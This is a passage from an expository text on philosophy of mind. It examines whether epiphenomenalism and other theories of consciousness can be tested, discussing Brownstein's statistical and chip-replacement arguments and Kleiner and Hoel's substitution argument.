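| An urge to move comes after the brain is committed to moving | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Every neural event that researchers trace has a sufficient physical cause | Expected | Expected | Evidence against |
| Pain changes the chances of neural events in a way that physics does not explain | Loses its main argument | Loses its main argument | Strong evidence for |

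No discovery in the table favours epiphenomenalism over identity theory, and adding more discoveries would not change this. The two theories agree about every physical event, and experiments produce only physical records, so any result, like a report of pain, is equally probable on both. Anyone who prefers one theory needs other reasons, such as simplicity or the difficulty of seeing how a brain state could be a pain.

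### A statistical test?

Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, agrees that epiphenomenalism cannot be proved, because past brain states and experiences will always have occurred together whether or not experiences have effects. Brownstein concludes that epiphenomenalism has the structure of an unscientific theory, but thinks it could be disproved statistically, by showing how unlikely our behaviour would be if experience had no effects.

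The argument involves an imaginary island of people who have been zombies from birth and have never met anyone conscious. Brownstein thinks they would be extremely unlikely to start discussing what it is like to see colours, because they would have nowhere to get the idea. If our world contains such talk without experience causing it, the particles must have started in a very special arrangement that happened to produce it.

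Brownstein proposes the following test, which uses a version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions:

1. Start with the present world, in which people talk about their experiences.
2. Calculate backwards to find where the particles were at an earlier time.
3. Move them slightly at random, in keeping with the usual quantum probabilities.
4. Calculate forwards again, leaving experience out.

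Brownstein predicts that talk about experience would no longer appear. Nobody could carry out this calculation for a brain, let alone a planet, and Brownstein does not offer a smaller version. Moving the particles would probably alter history in many ways, so the loss of particular people and books would not show that experience has effects. The relevant question is whether creatures with brains like ours would still tend to talk about experience. Chalmers's artificial agent might find redness puzzling whether or not it was conscious, which is a reason to think that they would.

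If the test worked, it would also count against identity theory, since identity theorists also think that ordinary physical processes produce everything we say. Brownstein accepts that the test is about whether physics is complete. On the proposed theory, experiences influence which quantum outcomes occur, and the standard rule for calculating quantum probabilities is not quite right. Physicists could test that claim, as in the example of the neurons, but Brownstein reports no measurements that support it.

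Brownstein also imagines a surgeon who replaces the part of someone's brain that handles colour with a computer chip that does the same job. Suppose the chip produces no experience of colour. When asked to pick out a green object, the person would choose correctly but, according to Brownstein, would be aware of choosing by a hunch rather than by seeing green. Their behaviour would then differ from before, so the experience must have had an effect.

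Suppose a surgeon replaces the part of a person's brain that processes colour with a chip that does exactly the same job. The chip sends the rest of the brain the same signals as before, so the person still says "I can see that it's green" with the usual confidence. If they say they are only guessing, the chip is not doing the same job. An epiphenomenalist expects no change in what the person says, and so does an identity theorist who thinks the pattern of signals is what matters. The surgeon would learn whether the chip was a good copy, but not whether the person still experienced colour.

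### Testing theories of consciousness

Epiphenomenalists also need a theory of which brain states produce which experiences. Such a theory seems easier to test than epiphenomenalism itself. A researcher can measure a person's brain activity, use the theory to predict what the person is experiencing, and compare the prediction with what the person says.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) points out that testing a theory of consciousness differs from an ordinary scientific test. An astronomer can compare a predicted position with an observed one, but researchers cannot observe another person's experience and have to infer it from reports or other behaviour. A theory fails when its prediction does not match the inference, so the result depends on whether the method of inference is reliable.

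In *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel argue that relying on reports to test theories of consciousness leads to a dilemma. Suppose that, according to a theory, experience requires feedback loops, which return signals to parts of the network they have already passed through. Any network with loops that runs for a limited number of steps can be replaced by a larger one without loops that gives the same answers. Both networks output "I see red" when shown a tomato, so researchers infer the same experience in both. But the theory predicts that only the network with loops has an experience. At least one prediction is wrong, so the theory is false.

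Kleiner and Hoel generalise this into what they call the substitution argument. If a theory's predictions are independent of the reports, we can change a system's inner workings while keeping its reports the same, and at least one of the theory's predictions will be wrong. Given how researchers now rely on reports, Kleiner and Hoel conclude that probably no current theory is correct. A theory can avoid this if its predictions depend entirely on the reports, for instance if it implies that anything that reports an experience has one. But then its predictions can never conflict with the reports, so nothing could show that the theory is false.

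Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that a broad class of functionalist theories escapes the dilemma because no such substitutes exist for them. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) instead extends the dilemma to functionalist and computational theories, as part of an argument that language models are not conscious. It claims that every program has a substitute that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so a theory that treats the two differently is false. One of its targets is the theory that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it, since a substitute might give the same answers without any such thought.

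The argument assumes that reports are equally trustworthy in the original and the substitute. Epiphenomenalists can reject this assumption because they already accept that a zombie would say "that hurts" and be wrong, and they can say the same about the network without loops. Their theory then survives, but they have to explain why they trust reports from people. They can answer that people's brains are in the states that produce experience, but the reports were supposed to help them find that out.

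Identity theorists who think pain is a particular kind of circuit have the same difficulty, because a different circuit might produce the same complaints. Interactionists have less difficulty because they think experience helps cause reports. On their view, a substitute without experience would not say the same things unless something else had the same effects as experience.

Kleiner and Hoel take their result as a reason to change how researchers test theories of consciousness, not to abandon such tests. Researchers might, for example, rely less on reports. But any replacement would still be a physical measurement, and if epiphenomenalism is true, experience has no effect on physical measurements.
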